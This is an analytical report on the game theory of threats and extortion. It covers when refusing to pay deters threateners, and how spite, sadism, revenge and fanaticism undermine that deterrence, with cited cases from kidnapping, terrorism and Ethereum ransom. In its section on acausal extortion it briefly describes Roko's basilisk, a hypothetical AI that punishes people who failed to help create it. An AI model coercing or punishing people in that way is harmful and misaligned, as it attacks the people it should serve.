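# Threateners who gain from harm itself and are not deterred by refusal

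## How refusing threats is supposed to deter them

A threat is a statement by one agent that it will harm another unless the other meets a demand. Kidnappers and blackmailers make threats for money, and governments make them over borders and trade. Common advice is never to give in, because doing so invites more threats. Some states have made this official policy. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the United States, for example, publicly refuses to pay ransom to terrorists.

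The advice to refuse threats assumes that someone who expects no payment has no reason to make a threat. This is plausible for a threatener who wants money and regards violence as a nuisance, but much less so for one who would enjoy the violence or would go ahead regardless of what they expected the target to do.

### Threats and offers

The threatener is the agent who makes a threat, and the target is the agent who must answer it. The demand is what the threatener asks for. Execution means carrying out the threatened harm after the target has refused. A refusal policy is a standing rule, known or predictable to others, of never meeting a demand backed by a threat. The rule has to be known or predictable because it can't deter threateners who have no way to detect it.

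Game theorists also use "threat" to mean a dangerous feature of a situation, such as one player's option of hurting another. *Credible Threats* (2025) distinguishes this sense from the threat as a message. Here the word refers to the message. This includes one unusual case, described below, where the target works out the message without receiving it.

Offers and threats have the same logical form, since both propose that one party will do something if, and only if, the other does something first. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, from a drug company. Since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, most philosophers have told the two apart by a baseline, meaning how things would have gone for the recipient without the proposal. They compare this baseline with whichever outcome of the proposal the recipient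 likes less. For a robber's victim, that outcome is keeping her purse and getting hurt. Without the robber, she would normally have kept her purse and come to no harm, so the proposal makes her worse off and is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, the less attractive outcome is paying nothing and getting no holiday. He was already in that position, so the proposal is an offer.

The baseline is clear in these examples but hard to find in others, especially where the threatener would have done the harm anyway. A target still needs some way to tell threats from trades, because an agent that refused every conditional proposal could not trade. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a forum post on decision theory, points out that by the time the target is choosing, the baseline is no longer available, and the remaining payoffs may look just like those of a trade. A reader's comment below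 the post suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether the agent wants the proposer to pick him, as a customer would, or to pick somebody else, as a target would.

### A worked case

Five quantities describe a simple threat:

- h is the target's loss from execution;
- d is the demand;
- c is the threatener's cost of execution;
- k is the threatener's cost of finding and approaching a target;
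- g is the value the threatener places on the harm itself, apart from any concession.

Suppose that h = 100, d = 40, c = 10, k = 5 and g = 0. With g at zero, the threatener is an ordinary one, who gains only from the concession and loses by carrying out the threat. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target pays | d − k = 35 | −d = −40 |
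| Target refuses, threatener backs down | −k = −5 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | g − c − k = −15 | −h = −100 |

These numbers meet the conditions that *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets for extortion. The threatener does best if the target pays, and paying leaves the target worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat hurts the target and leaves the threatener worse off than backing down or never making the threat.

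Once the target has refused, the approach cost is already sunk, and the threatener must choose between backing down (−5) and carrying out the threat (−15). A threatener who is still free to choose backs down, and a target who foresees this has no reason to pay. Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) shows in a formal model that a threat extracts nothing if it is costly to execute and the threatener cannot commit to executing it. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he had given in 1959, treats the cost of execution as something that makes a threat inherently implausible, which the threatener must overcome.

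A threatener can make its threat credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. It can hand the task to a machine or an accomplice, or stake its reputation on following through. If the target is convinced, it expects to lose 40 by paying or 100 by refusing, so paying looks sensible.

Paying a threatener looks sensible only if the threatened harm exceeds the demand. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives a counterexample in instructions written for a language model, in which a rude diner threatens to destroy his meal unless the restaurant owner pays him $10,000. For blackmail to succeed, the victim should also believe that the harm will follow if she refuses and will not follow if she pays, according to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020).

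Before making an approach, a threatener that expects payment expects to gain 35, so it goes ahead. One that expects refusal expects to lose 5 or 15, depending on whether it has committed itself to carrying out the threat, so it does better not to approach. A target known to pay therefore ends up at −40, a target known to refuse ends up at 0, and neither suffers the loss of 100.

A policy of refusing protects the target only by making others less likely to threaten it. Once a threatener has made a threat and is committed to carrying it out, refusing leaves the target 60 worse off than paying. A target that has always paid and then refuses without warning suffers the full loss of 100 and deters no one, except perhaps the next threatener. A target that would secretly pay is safe as long as everyone believes it would refuse.

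Refusal can deter a threatener who isn't certain the target will refuse. Let p be the threatener's estimate of the chance that the target pays. A threatener who will back down if refused expects to gain 40p − 5, which is positive when p is above 12.5%. One who has committed itself to carrying out the threat if refused expects to gain 40p − 10(1 − p) − 5, which is positive only when p is above 30%. The commitment makes the threatener more frightening, but it also means the threatener expects to gain only from threatening targets who are more likely to pay.

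Deterrence also depends on the approach cost, k. If k were zero, a bluffer would lose nothing by threatening everyone, including refusers. A refusal policy would then stop the payments but not the threats, though the bluffer would not carry them out.

Other threateners may also be watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that meeting a $10,000 demand can cost the target much more than $10,000, because others learn from the payment that this target pays. So even a target with no settled policy has a reason to refuse if it expects more threats and expects later threateners to hear what it did.

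### Threateners who act on a prediction

Reputation doesn't help in a single encounter that nobody else sees. But the threatener may still be able to predict that the target will refuse, and that prediction alone can deter the threat.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly whether the target will pay, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he will. The problem is whether the target should pay once he receives her letter.

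Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, ranks actions by what they cause. The program is already running, so refusing causes a loss of $1,000,000 and paying causes a loss of $1,000. The target therefore pays, and the blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. If the target were the sort of agent who refuses, he would have received no letter. The causal reasoner also pays in an earlier version of the case, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), which involves a computer virus, a demand for $100 million and a loss of at least $150 million to each side.

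Logical decision theory is a family of theories, including functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer to the same sum, so it makes no sense to imagine one answer changing without the other. A good prediction of a decision is tied to the decision in the same way. The target of mechanical blackmail therefore compares a world in which his procedure outputs "pay", where the letter comes and he loses $1,000, with a world in which it outputs "refuse", where the letter almost certainly never comes. He refuses, and would refuse even with the letter in his hand. He needs no prior vow to do this. Arbital's *Introduction to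 Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives the example of an autonomous organisation whose code anyone can read. Its general method of evaluating decisions leads it never to give in to blackmail, without any special rule about blackmail.

The theory recommends whichever policy does best against the threateners an agent actually faces, which is not always refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusing costs an average of $900 and paying costs $1,000, so their agent still refuses. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011% as an example of a rate at which paying is better, presumably a typo for 0.11%.) Because the demand is so small next to the harm, paying becomes the better policy even if refusal fails to prevent only a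 tiny share of threats.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes that refusing is rational, even when the prediction is perfect. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he agrees that people known to refuse hush money do not get blackmailed, but thinks it irrational to refuse once the demand has come. On his view, a disposition can be worth having and still lead to a bad choice. The dispute matters less for deterrence than it might seem, because a causal reasoner who saw the blackmailer coming would gladly pay for a device that made refusal binding, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, and the device would deter the blackmailer just as well.

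A more awkward problem is that the threatener can have a policy too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* imagines two agents who can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the target will refuse, and give up. Or the target might see that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution, and it is hard to see how there could be one unless something further settles whose policy responds to whose. The usual case for refusal assumes that the threatener's policy responds to the target's.

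Acausal extortion is extortion in which the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of the other. The forum encyclopedia entry *Acausal Trade* describes the cooperative version, in which two agents each do something the other values, even though they may have no direct evidence of each other's existence. They might predict each other by knowing each other's code, running simulations, or reasoning about what any capable agent with certain goals would do. In the hostile version, the target gives something up because it infers that a distant agent would otherwise do harm. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who failed to help create it.

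*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post for people distressed by the idea, reprints Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that acausal extortion fails against humans. He argues that nobody knows enough about such an agent to set up the prediction that the extortion requires. He also argues that by the time the agent could punish anyone, doing so would use up resources and gain it nothing, so the agent would prefer to be believed without carrying out the threat. This second argument again relies on the resources that punishment uses up, and it assumes that the agent does not value punishment in itself.

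### What the argument assumes

Three assumptions about the threatener run through all of these cases.

1. It wants the concession.
2. It loses by execution, so that carrying out the threat against a refuser leaves it worse off than if it had stayed away.
3. It adjusts to the target's policy, which means that it can form some estimate of whether the target will pay and that the estimate affects what it does.

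An agent that does not want the concession is an attacker using the demand as a pretext. The other two assumptions can fail even when the demand is sincere. A kidnapper may want the ransom and also want the hostage dead. A program may send out demands and carry out the harm on a timer, with nobody checking who pays. Shavell and Spier note that their result changes when the threatener benefits from carrying out the threat. Whether the threat works then depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after being paid. The rest of this report considers what a refusal policy is worth against a threatener who gains from carrying out the threat, or whose conduct does not depend on the policy.

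## The point at which refusal stops deterring

In the worked case, g, the value that the threatener places on the harm itself, was zero. Raising g changes only the outcome in which the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. That outcome is worth g − c − k to the threatener, while backing down is still worth −k and staying away is still worth 0.

A threatener who knows that the target will refuse can't look forward to a payment, so these three numbers are all it has to compare. Backing down is worse than staying away as long as the approach costs something. The only reason to approach a known refuser is therefore to carry out the threat, which is worthwhile if g − c − k is above zero. So refusal deters the threatener only if

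g < c + k.

The demand doesn't appear in this condition. A known refuser gets the same protection whether the threatener hoped for 40 or for 4,000.

Once a target refuses, the threatener has already spent k on the approach, so it prefers carrying out the threat to backing down whenever g is greater than c. If g lies between c and c + k, the threat is therefore credible without a machine, accomplice or reputation to back it, but the threatener still stays away from a known refuser because the harm alone doesn't justify the approach. This range has width k, so if k is zero, refusal stops deterring as soon as the threat becomes credible.

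Economists who study terrorism have reached a similar result. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list the conditions for such a policy to work in that model. Terrorists have to believe the pledge, and the government has to know in advance what it will lose by refusing, since it may break the pledge if they seize someone important enough. The government also has to spend enough on protection to stop hostage-taking from succeeding. Finally, the terrorists must gain only from concessions. A group they call "fanatical" gains from a failed negotiation, through publicity or martyrdom, and may attack even if it believes the pledge. The requirement about concessions is slightly stricter than necessary, because a group that gains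 from a refusal can still be deterred if that gain is less than c + k.

### Four threateners

With c = 10 and k = 5, refusal deters any threatener whose g is below 15. The table compares four threateners who each demand 40 and threaten a loss of 100. It assumes for now that a threatener who is paid keeps its word.

| Value of the harm (g) | Target pays | Target refuses, threatener backs down | Target refuses, threatener executes | Response to a known refuser |
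|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −5 | −15 | Stays away |
| 12 | 35 | −5 | −3 | Stays away |
| 30 | 35 | −5 | 15 | Approaches and executes |
| 130 | 35 | −5 | 115 | Approaches and executes |

The threatener with g = 0 is the ordinary one from the worked case, and refusal deters it.

Refusal also deters the threatener with g = 12, which would lose 3 by approaching a known refuser and carrying out the threat. But if it approaches a refuser by mistake, it carries out the threat, because it would lose 5 by backing down. The target then loses 100, even though its policy would have worked if the threatener had known about it.

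This threatener is also more likely to make the mistake. If p is its estimate of the chance that the target pays, it expects to gain 40p + 2(1 − p) − 5, which is positive when p is above about 8%. At g = 14, that threshold falls below 3%. For an ordinary threatener, it was 12.5% if bluffing and 30% if committed to carrying out the threat. As g approaches c + k, the threatener must be surer of a refusal before it stays away, so a reputation for refusing that deters bluffers may not deter this threatener.

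At g = 30, no reputation for refusing will deter the threatener. It gains 15 from a refuser and 35 from a payer, so it prefers to be paid but profits from the approach whatever it believes about the target. After a refusal, carrying out the threat is worth g − c = 20 to it, so it would be better off accepting any payment above 20 and holding back. The target would rather lose any sum up to 100 than suffer the harm. This threatener is therefore payable, since a payment between 20 and 100 leaves both sides better off than execution.

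The threatener with g = 130 gains 115 by approaching a refuser and carrying out the threat. Once it has made the approach, execution is worth 120, so it would stop only for more than that. The target would lose less by suffering the harm, so no payment would benefit both of them and the threatener is unpayable. In general, an undeterred threatener is payable if g − c is less than h and the target has the money. If the threatener with g = 130 demands 40, it can't be sincerely offering to hold back. Either the demand is a pretext, or the threatener means to take the money and do the harm anyway.

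### Whether a payment buys safety

Once paid, an ordinary threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, because it would lose 10 by doing so. But a threatener who values the harm, with g = 30, can take the 40 and then gain another 20 by carrying out the threat, for a total of 55 instead of 35. Calling this threatener payable therefore assumes that it would lose the payment, or something else worth more than 20, by breaking its word.

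*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) studies a threat with this structure. The cryptocurrency Ethereum relies on validators, which check transactions and must deposit 32 units of the currency as a stake. If a validator appears to act maliciously, the network destroys some or all of its stake, a penalty known as slashing. A criminal who steals a validator's signing key can't withdraw the stake, but can threaten the owner with slashing by misbehaving in the validator's name.

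In the model, the attacker's cost of forcing the penalty can be negative, meaning that carrying out the threat is profitable. For instance, the network gives a small reward to whoever reports an offence, though an attacker couldn't be sure of claiming it first. When the cost is negative, the threat is credible without any commitment, and a ransom prevents the attacker from carrying it out only if the ransom is larger than the profit from doing so. This profit is money rather than pleasure in the victim's loss, but it enters the calculation in the same way as g.

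The attacker also has a reason to take the ransom, keep the key and demand more. Bhudia and colleagues suggest that it could win the victim's trust with a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that applies agreed terms. If the ransom arrives by the deadline, the program signs the validator out of the network, and if it doesn't, the program triggers slashing. A validator that is waiting to leave can still be slashed, so the victim should refuse any contract that releases the ransom before the exit is complete. Few kidnappers could offer a comparable guarantee, so the table makes paying look better than it often would be in a kidnapping.

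### Diversion to targets who pay

Refusal may still be useful against the threatener with g = 30. Suppose it has time for only one target and knows who would pay. It gains 35 from threatening a payer and 15 from threatening a refuser, so it threatens the payer. The refuser escapes, even though threatening them would also have been profitable.

This protection works only if other targets pay and the threatener can recognise them. Payers must also be fairly cheap to reach, because the threatener stops preferring a payer who costs 25 or more to approach when a refuser costs 5. The threatener must also lack the time or means to attack both, or it will take the 35 from the payer and then attack the refuser for another 15. If everyone refuses, the threatener has no better target. One target's refusal policy can therefore seem to work well without reducing the total number of attacks.

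Sandler and Arce model this kind of displacement, though in their model it results from protective spending rather than refusal. A fanatical group is going to attack either a business or a tourist site, and extra protection at one makes an attack on the other more likely. Each pays for its own protection without counting the harm it shifts to the other, so businesses spend more than would be best for businesses and tourist sites together. Terrorists made a similar switch after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, moving from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping.

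There is also some evidence that kidnappers seek out payers. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimate that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. These increases could include both new kidnappings and ones that would otherwise have happened to somebody else.

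Evidence that refusing prevents kidnappings is weaker. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that RAND Corporation research in the early 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and whether further kidnappings occurred. Kidnappers may not know about or believe a policy of refusal, and some may not care because holding hostages serves other aims. These findings cover different periods but needn't conflict, because payments can attract kidnappers who want money while others still have enough reason to carry on when refused.

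Refusal doesn't divert the threatener with g = 130, which gains 115 by harming either a refuser or someone willing to pay 40 on condition of safety. It would turn down the conditional payment because it gains more by carrying out the threat. It therefore chooses between such targets on other grounds, such as who is easiest to reach or whose suffering it values most. The exception is a target who pays first and trusts the threatener to keep its word. The threatener can keep the 40 and still carry out the threat, gaining 155, so a refuser at least avoids becoming a more attractive target in this way.

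### When the payment is itself a harm

So far, g has covered only the harm done by carrying out the threat. But a threatener who wants the target to be worse off may also enjoy seeing it lose money. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. They note that spite can make a conflict seem less bad, because the spiteful side welcomes the other side's losses, and can make winning more attractive, because it leaves the other side with a smaller share.

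A simple way to include this is to let s be the value that the threatener places on each unit the target loses. The value of the harm is then g = sh. A payment of x is worth x as money and another sx as a loss to the target. Once the threatener has made its approach, the payment is enough to stop it if

(1 + s)x > sh − c.

With h = 100, a threatener with g = 130 has s = 1.3. When only execution counted as a harm, it needed a payment of more than 120. If the payment also counts as a harm, a payment of x is worth 2.3x to the threatener, so anything above about 52 is enough. The target would much rather lose 52 than 100, so it can buy off a threatener that had seemed impossible to buy off.

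The same is true for any value of s, however large. If the target pays 100, it loses as much as it would from execution, while the threatener gains 100 and saves the 10 that execution would have cost. At a slightly lower price, both sides do better than they would under execution. A deal is therefore always possible with this kind of spite, as long as the target has enough money and can transfer it freely.

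If the target's wealth is limited, there may be no payment large enough to stop the threatener. If the target owns only 50, handing over everything is worth 115 to the threatener, while carrying out the threat is worth 120. At this limit, no threatener with s above 1.2 can be paid enough to stop. The limit is likely to matter most when the threat is of death or serious injury, because people may value their lives at far more than they own. The argument also assumes that the threatener values all kinds of loss equally. A threatener who wants to watch somebody suffer physically may take little pleasure in their financial loss, in which case the original figure of 120 is closer to the truth.

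None of this makes refusal work any better. A refuser makes no payment, so the threatener's gain is still sh − c − k, and refusal deters the threatener only if s is below (c + k)/h, or 0.15 here. When h is large relative to c + k, refusal can fail to deter even a mildly spiteful threatener, who values the target's losses less than a fifth as much as their own gains.

But diversion becomes more likely. If the threatener with s = 1.3 can find someone who will pay 60, it prefers that target, because it gains 133 from the payer and 115 from a refuser.

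### Spite in markets and auctions

A spiteful threatener finds an extortion payment doubly attractive because it enriches the threatener and leaves the target worse off than if nothing had happened. Spite makes ordinary trade less attractive, because trade also benefits the other side.

Spite may not change behaviour in a large competitive market. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) considers buyers who care about what others have but are too small to affect prices. If each buyer's ranking of goods for personal use doesn't depend on what others have, and each always wants more, the market reaches the same equilibria as it would with selfish buyers. Envious or spiteful buyers can't change what others consume through their own purchases, so they buy as if they didn't care. The result may still be inefficient when their feelings about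 others are counted.

Spite can prevent trade when there are only a few traders. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) studies markets in which some people own one good, the rest own another, and each decides how much to offer. Total offers on the two sides set the price. No trade is always a possible equilibrium, because offering something is pointless if nobody else does. With selfish traders and large enough gains from trade, there is also an equilibrium in which they trade, but spite can remove that equilibrium.

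In one example with two traders on each side, both owners of the first good subtract from their own satisfaction half that of each trader on the other side. Anything they offer benefits people they want to see worse off, and the only equilibrium left is one without trade. In another example, a trader is spiteful only towards a rival selling the same good. One set of offers looks like an equilibrium by the usual test, in which small changes bring no gain, but it is the spiteful trader's worst choice, and again no trade takes place.

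A threatener is more like these traders than like a shopper in a large market, because its actions directly affect the target. The comparison also shows why willingness to make a deal isn't evidence of goodwill, since the same spite that stops a trader from selling to someone can make a threatener more willing to accept that person's money.

In a second-price auction, a losing bidder can harm the winner for free. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a losing bidder who knows the winning bid can raise their own to just below it. The winner then pays more, and the loser still pays nothing. Because c and k are both zero, any g above zero makes the harm worthwhile, even though nobody makes a threat. In Israel's 2020 auction of mobile frequencies, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than a rival for an inferior bundle, and its chief executive later complained that the other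 bidders had chosen to hurt it.

Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, ask which single-item auctions give bidders no opportunity to hurt others out of spite. Their bidders care first about their own payoff and hurt others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. To prevent even this weakest form of spite while making honest bidding safe and sensible, an auction has to offer the item to one bidder at a time, in a fixed order and at prices set in advance. The seller then can't treat all bidders alike, or guarantee that nobody outbids the winner and still loses, except by never selling the item.

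### Ratios for the feasibility of extortion

Tobias Baumann's essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers a different way to judge when extortion is likely. In its main example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000. Baumann compares the payoffs using three ratios:

- r₁ is what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what it loses by execution. For Alice this is 1,000/500 = 2.
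- r₂ is what the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss it would suffer from execution. For Bob this is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- t, the threat ratio, is the target's loss from execution divided by the threatener's. Here it is 10,000/500 = 20.

Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. Alice's threat meets all three conditions. It would fail the first if the button cost her $5,000, and it would fail the second if she demanded $9,000, because Bob would lose almost as much by paying as by refusing.

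*Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges that the ratios leave out what the threatener loses by making a threat. In this report's symbols, r₁ is d/(c − g), r₂ is d/(h − d) and t is h/(c − g). Both r₁ and t assume that the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, because each divides by that loss. r₂ does not assume this, since it depends only on the target's payoffs.

With h = 100, d = 40, c = 10 and g = 0, r₁ is 4, r₂ is about 0.67 and t is 10. Raising g doesn't change r₂, but r₁ and t grow without limit as g approaches 10, because the threatener then loses almost nothing on balance by carrying out the threat. At g = 10, r₁ and t are undefined. At g = 12 they are −20 and −50, so anyone who applied the rule of thumb literally would conclude that extortion had become infeasible, when in fact the threat had become credible by itself.

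The ratios break down when g reaches c, but refusal goes on deterring until g reaches c + k. Refusal can also deter when the ratios favour the threatener. At g = 0 all three ratios do, yet a known refuser is perfectly safe.

The threat ratio is still informative if it is calculated from material costs alone, because its inverse is the amount of spite above which the threatener gains from carrying out the threat. With t = 20, Alice needs to value each dollar that Bob loses at only a little over five cents for pressing the button to be worth the $500 it costs her. The cheap, destructive threats that are useful to extortionists therefore also take the least malice to carry out.

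Baumann suggests that targets lower r₁ by building up resources that a threatener can't use. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice couldn't extort him by threatening to press a button that would annul it and erase everything he had learned, because he would have nothing she wanted. This protects Bob if Alice wants money. But if her enjoyment of his loss would make up for whatever she loses by pressing the button, she can press it anyway, and Bob has nothing to offer her to stop.

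## Kinds of threatener who gain from harm, with real cases

Threateners value harm for different reasons, and the reason affects whether anything the target does can change g. An insulting refusal might raise g for someone who wants revenge, while someone who wants publicity may lose interest if nobody is watching.

Cruel behaviour doesn't prove that g is above zero. Most people dislike hurting others, and this dislike is part of c, the cost of execution. A callous kidnapper lacks this dislike, so his threats are easier to believe, but he doesn't necessarily gain from carrying them out. Even if c fell to zero, refusal would still deter him as long as the approach cost something. A kidnapper who beats a hostage only to hurry the family into paying doesn't value harm for itself either.

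The table lists the main reasons a threatener might act against someone known to refuse, and how each tends to change the effect of refusing, paying and punishing. Punishment normally works by raising c. Real threateners often have several of these motives.

| What drives the threatener | Refusal | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General spite | Leaves g unchanged | Appeals both as a gain and as the target's loss | Deters in the usual way |
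| Sadism | Leaves g unchanged, unless the target also hides its distress | Counts as a harm only if the loss hurts | Deters in the usual way |
| Vengefulness | Can raise g by adding a grievance | Can lower g if it passes for amends | Can add a grievance |
| Hatred of a group | Leaves g unchanged, because membership is what matters | May save one member and finance attacks on others | Deters some, but can feed the hatred |
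| Ideological duty to punish | Can confirm the target's guilt | May look like a betrayal of the cause | Works poorly on people willing to die |
| Gain from an audience | Can add to the drama | Works if it is worth more than the publicity | Can bring more publicity |
| Choice that ignores incentives | No effect | Works only if something checks for payment | Can deter only whoever set the threat in motion |

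### Spite and sadism

Macé and colleagues give three examples of spite: a general wish to frustrate others, a wish to harm wrongdoers, and a wish to harm members of a particular group. They think general spite is rare in people, at least for large harms, and vengeful spite is ubiquitous.

Sadism is an intrinsic preference that others suffer, whether or not their suffering brings pleasure. For example, someone may want a murderer to suffer, and think it right when he does, without enjoying it.

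Frustrating a person's wishes can satisfy spite even if the person never finds out, but sadism requires that they suffer. Suppose a composer wants his last work performed after his death, and an enemy burns the only copy the day after the funeral. This could satisfy the enemy's spite but not sadism, because it frustrates the composer's wish without causing him any suffering. Theories of what makes a life go well differ in a similar way, with some based on whether people get what they want and others on how their lives feel.

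In everyday life, the desire to frustrate someone's wishes and the desire to make him suffer usually go together. People who ruin somebody's plans generally do it to make him suffer, and might not bother if they thought he wouldn't mind.

The distinction between spite and sadism still matters to a target. A spiteful threatener counts a lost payment as a harm whether or not the target feels it, which is why, in the previous section, a payment of just over 52 could stop a threatener who valued execution at 130. If that threatener is a sadist and the target is too rich to miss the money, the payment is worth only its face value to the threatener, and the price goes back up to 120. So payment may not be an option against a sadist even when it would be against an equally spiteful threatener.

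A spiteful threatener has to find out what the target wants, and the target can mislead him about that. A sadist can instead watch for signs of pain and adjust, which gives him better information, but the target can try to hide those signs.

### Withholding visible distress

Suppose that a threatener's g of 30 comes entirely from watching the target's distress, in proportion to how much of it shows. If the target shows less than half as much as expected, g falls below 15, which is c + k in the worked case. Refusal would then deter the threatener, as long as he knew beforehand how little he would see. If he finds out only after making the approach, k is already spent, and he backs down only if g falls below 10, which would require the target to hide more than two-thirds of its distress.

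Hiding distress, like refusing, is therefore weaker protection when the threatener doesn't expect it. It also fails against anyone who is satisfied just to know that the target is suffering. Such a person can infer pain even if the target looks calm, particularly after doing something that would hurt anybody. A threatener who gets no reaction from a mild harm may also try a worse one instead of giving up.

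The evidence on this is indirect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which people could direct blasts of white noise at an innocent opponent. Among participants who scored high on one of several "dark" personality traits, only the sadists made the blasts louder once they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and effort to deliver the noise, even though it brought them no concession, which is what a g above c + k means in practice. The experiment suggests that not hitting back gives no protection from a sadist, but it didn't test whether hiding distress would.

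Hiding distress is also a lot to ask of a frightened person. When the target is a family or a country, someone will usually grieve visibly.

### Revenge, hatred and duty

A vengeful threatener wants to harm people who he thinks have wronged him or broken some rule. How much he values the harm depends on what he believes the target did, so the target may be able to reduce that value with an apology or evidence that somebody else was responsible. If a payment works as compensation as well as a bribe, a smaller sum may be enough.

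A vengeful person may not give up when revenge can no longer prevent further wrongs. According to a 2019 review by Jackson and others, cited by Macé and colleagues, people don't consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and they sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Revenge may have evolved because it discouraged mistreatment, and it can still give a threatener bargaining power, but people can want it even when it does neither.

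When a threatener hates a whole group, he values harm to anyone in it, so a target's good conduct gives much less protection. Macé and colleagues consider such hatred more widespread than general spite and think it played a large part in historical genocides and war crimes. A target's reputation for refusing may still divert the threatener to another member of the group who will give in. But if he hates the citizens of a country whose government forbids them all to make concessions, he may find no one in the group who will.

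A person can also harm others out of duty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary. Someone who believes that justice requires a punishment may dislike the violence but still place a very high value on carrying it out. For such a person, g measures the strength of the obligation.

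A threatener who acts from duty may be impossible to buy off, even if the target is rich. A fanatic may see any compromise as a betrayal of sacred values, and so regard taking money to spare an enemy as a loss. He might still accept something his cause approves of, such as the release of prisoners. Punishment also deters fanatics much less, since the most devoted will gladly die for the cause.

However, members of a movement vary more than its doctrine suggests. According to the same essay, some followers merely conform to the group and others are opportunists. A target may therefore be able to make a deal with one member that another would refuse to discuss.

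### Audiences and choices that ignore incentives

Some threateners gain from how other people react to the harm. They may want recruits, fame or a higher rank among their friends, and may not care how the target feels. How much they gain then depends on who sees the harm and what those people admire.

A hostage-taker may kill a hostage in public for the publicity, or to show future targets that threats are serious. The second motive depends on winning later concessions, so a general policy of refusal would remove it. Publicity could still be valuable even if nobody ever conceded again.

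A threatener that doesn't respond to incentives, such as a program on a timer, may gain nothing from the harm. A person with a delusion may also never consider whether the target will give in. Harming a refuser leaves the threatener worse off when g < c + k, but this deters only a threatener who weighs gains against losses. Sometimes the person who weighs them is not the one who does the harm. A commander may calculate carefully before giving an order that his soldiers carry out without thinking. A refusal can deter the commander if he knows of it before he gives the order, but it won't deter the soldiers once they arrive.

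### When refusal makes the threatener angrier

So far, the target's refusal has not changed g, except where the threatener might take it as a grievance. Dietrich's *Anti-terrorism politics and the risk of provoking* (2008) offers a way to think about that exception.

In Dietrich's model, each person cares about how much damage he causes and how much punishment he receives. A tougher government policy attaches more punishment to a given amount of damage. If people's preferences were fixed, a tougher policy would never increase terrorism. But Dietrich lets the policy change preferences too, so someone who was peaceful under a mild policy might want to cause damage under a tough one.

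A tougher policy then has two effects on damage. The deterrence effect is the change that would occur if preferences stayed the same, and the provocation effect is the further change that occurs because preferences change. Damage falls overall only if deterrence outweighs provocation. A government that ignores provocation will choose a tougher policy than it should, and Dietrich thinks this is an easy mistake to make. People who would turn violent under a new policy may behave peacefully beforehand, and may not know themselves how they would react.

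The paper is theoretical and makes no claim about how strong provocation is in practice. It is also about measures such as wars, embargoes and criminal penalties, which are harsher than refusing to pay. But a refusal can feel like contempt, especially to someone who thinks he is owed the money, and then the same reasoning applies.

The threatener with g = 12 normally stays away from refusers because c + k is 15. If a refusal raises g to 17, whether the policy still deters him depends on which of two kinds of provocation is involved.

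Dietrich's first possibility is that the threatener has a stable desire to reciprocate. He has always wanted to hurt people who take a hard line with him, so he already values harm to a known refuser at 17. He gains 2 by approaching and carrying out the threat, so the policy of refusal that was supposed to keep him away gives him a reason to approach.

Alternatively, being refused may change his personality, so that he wants revenge only afterwards. While deciding whether to approach, he still values the harm at 12 and expects to lose 3, so he leaves known refusers alone. This kind of provocation is dangerous mainly when a threatener misjudges the target. An ordinary threatener who approached a refuser by mistake would normally back down, but if anger raised his g from 0 to 12, he would carry out the threat.

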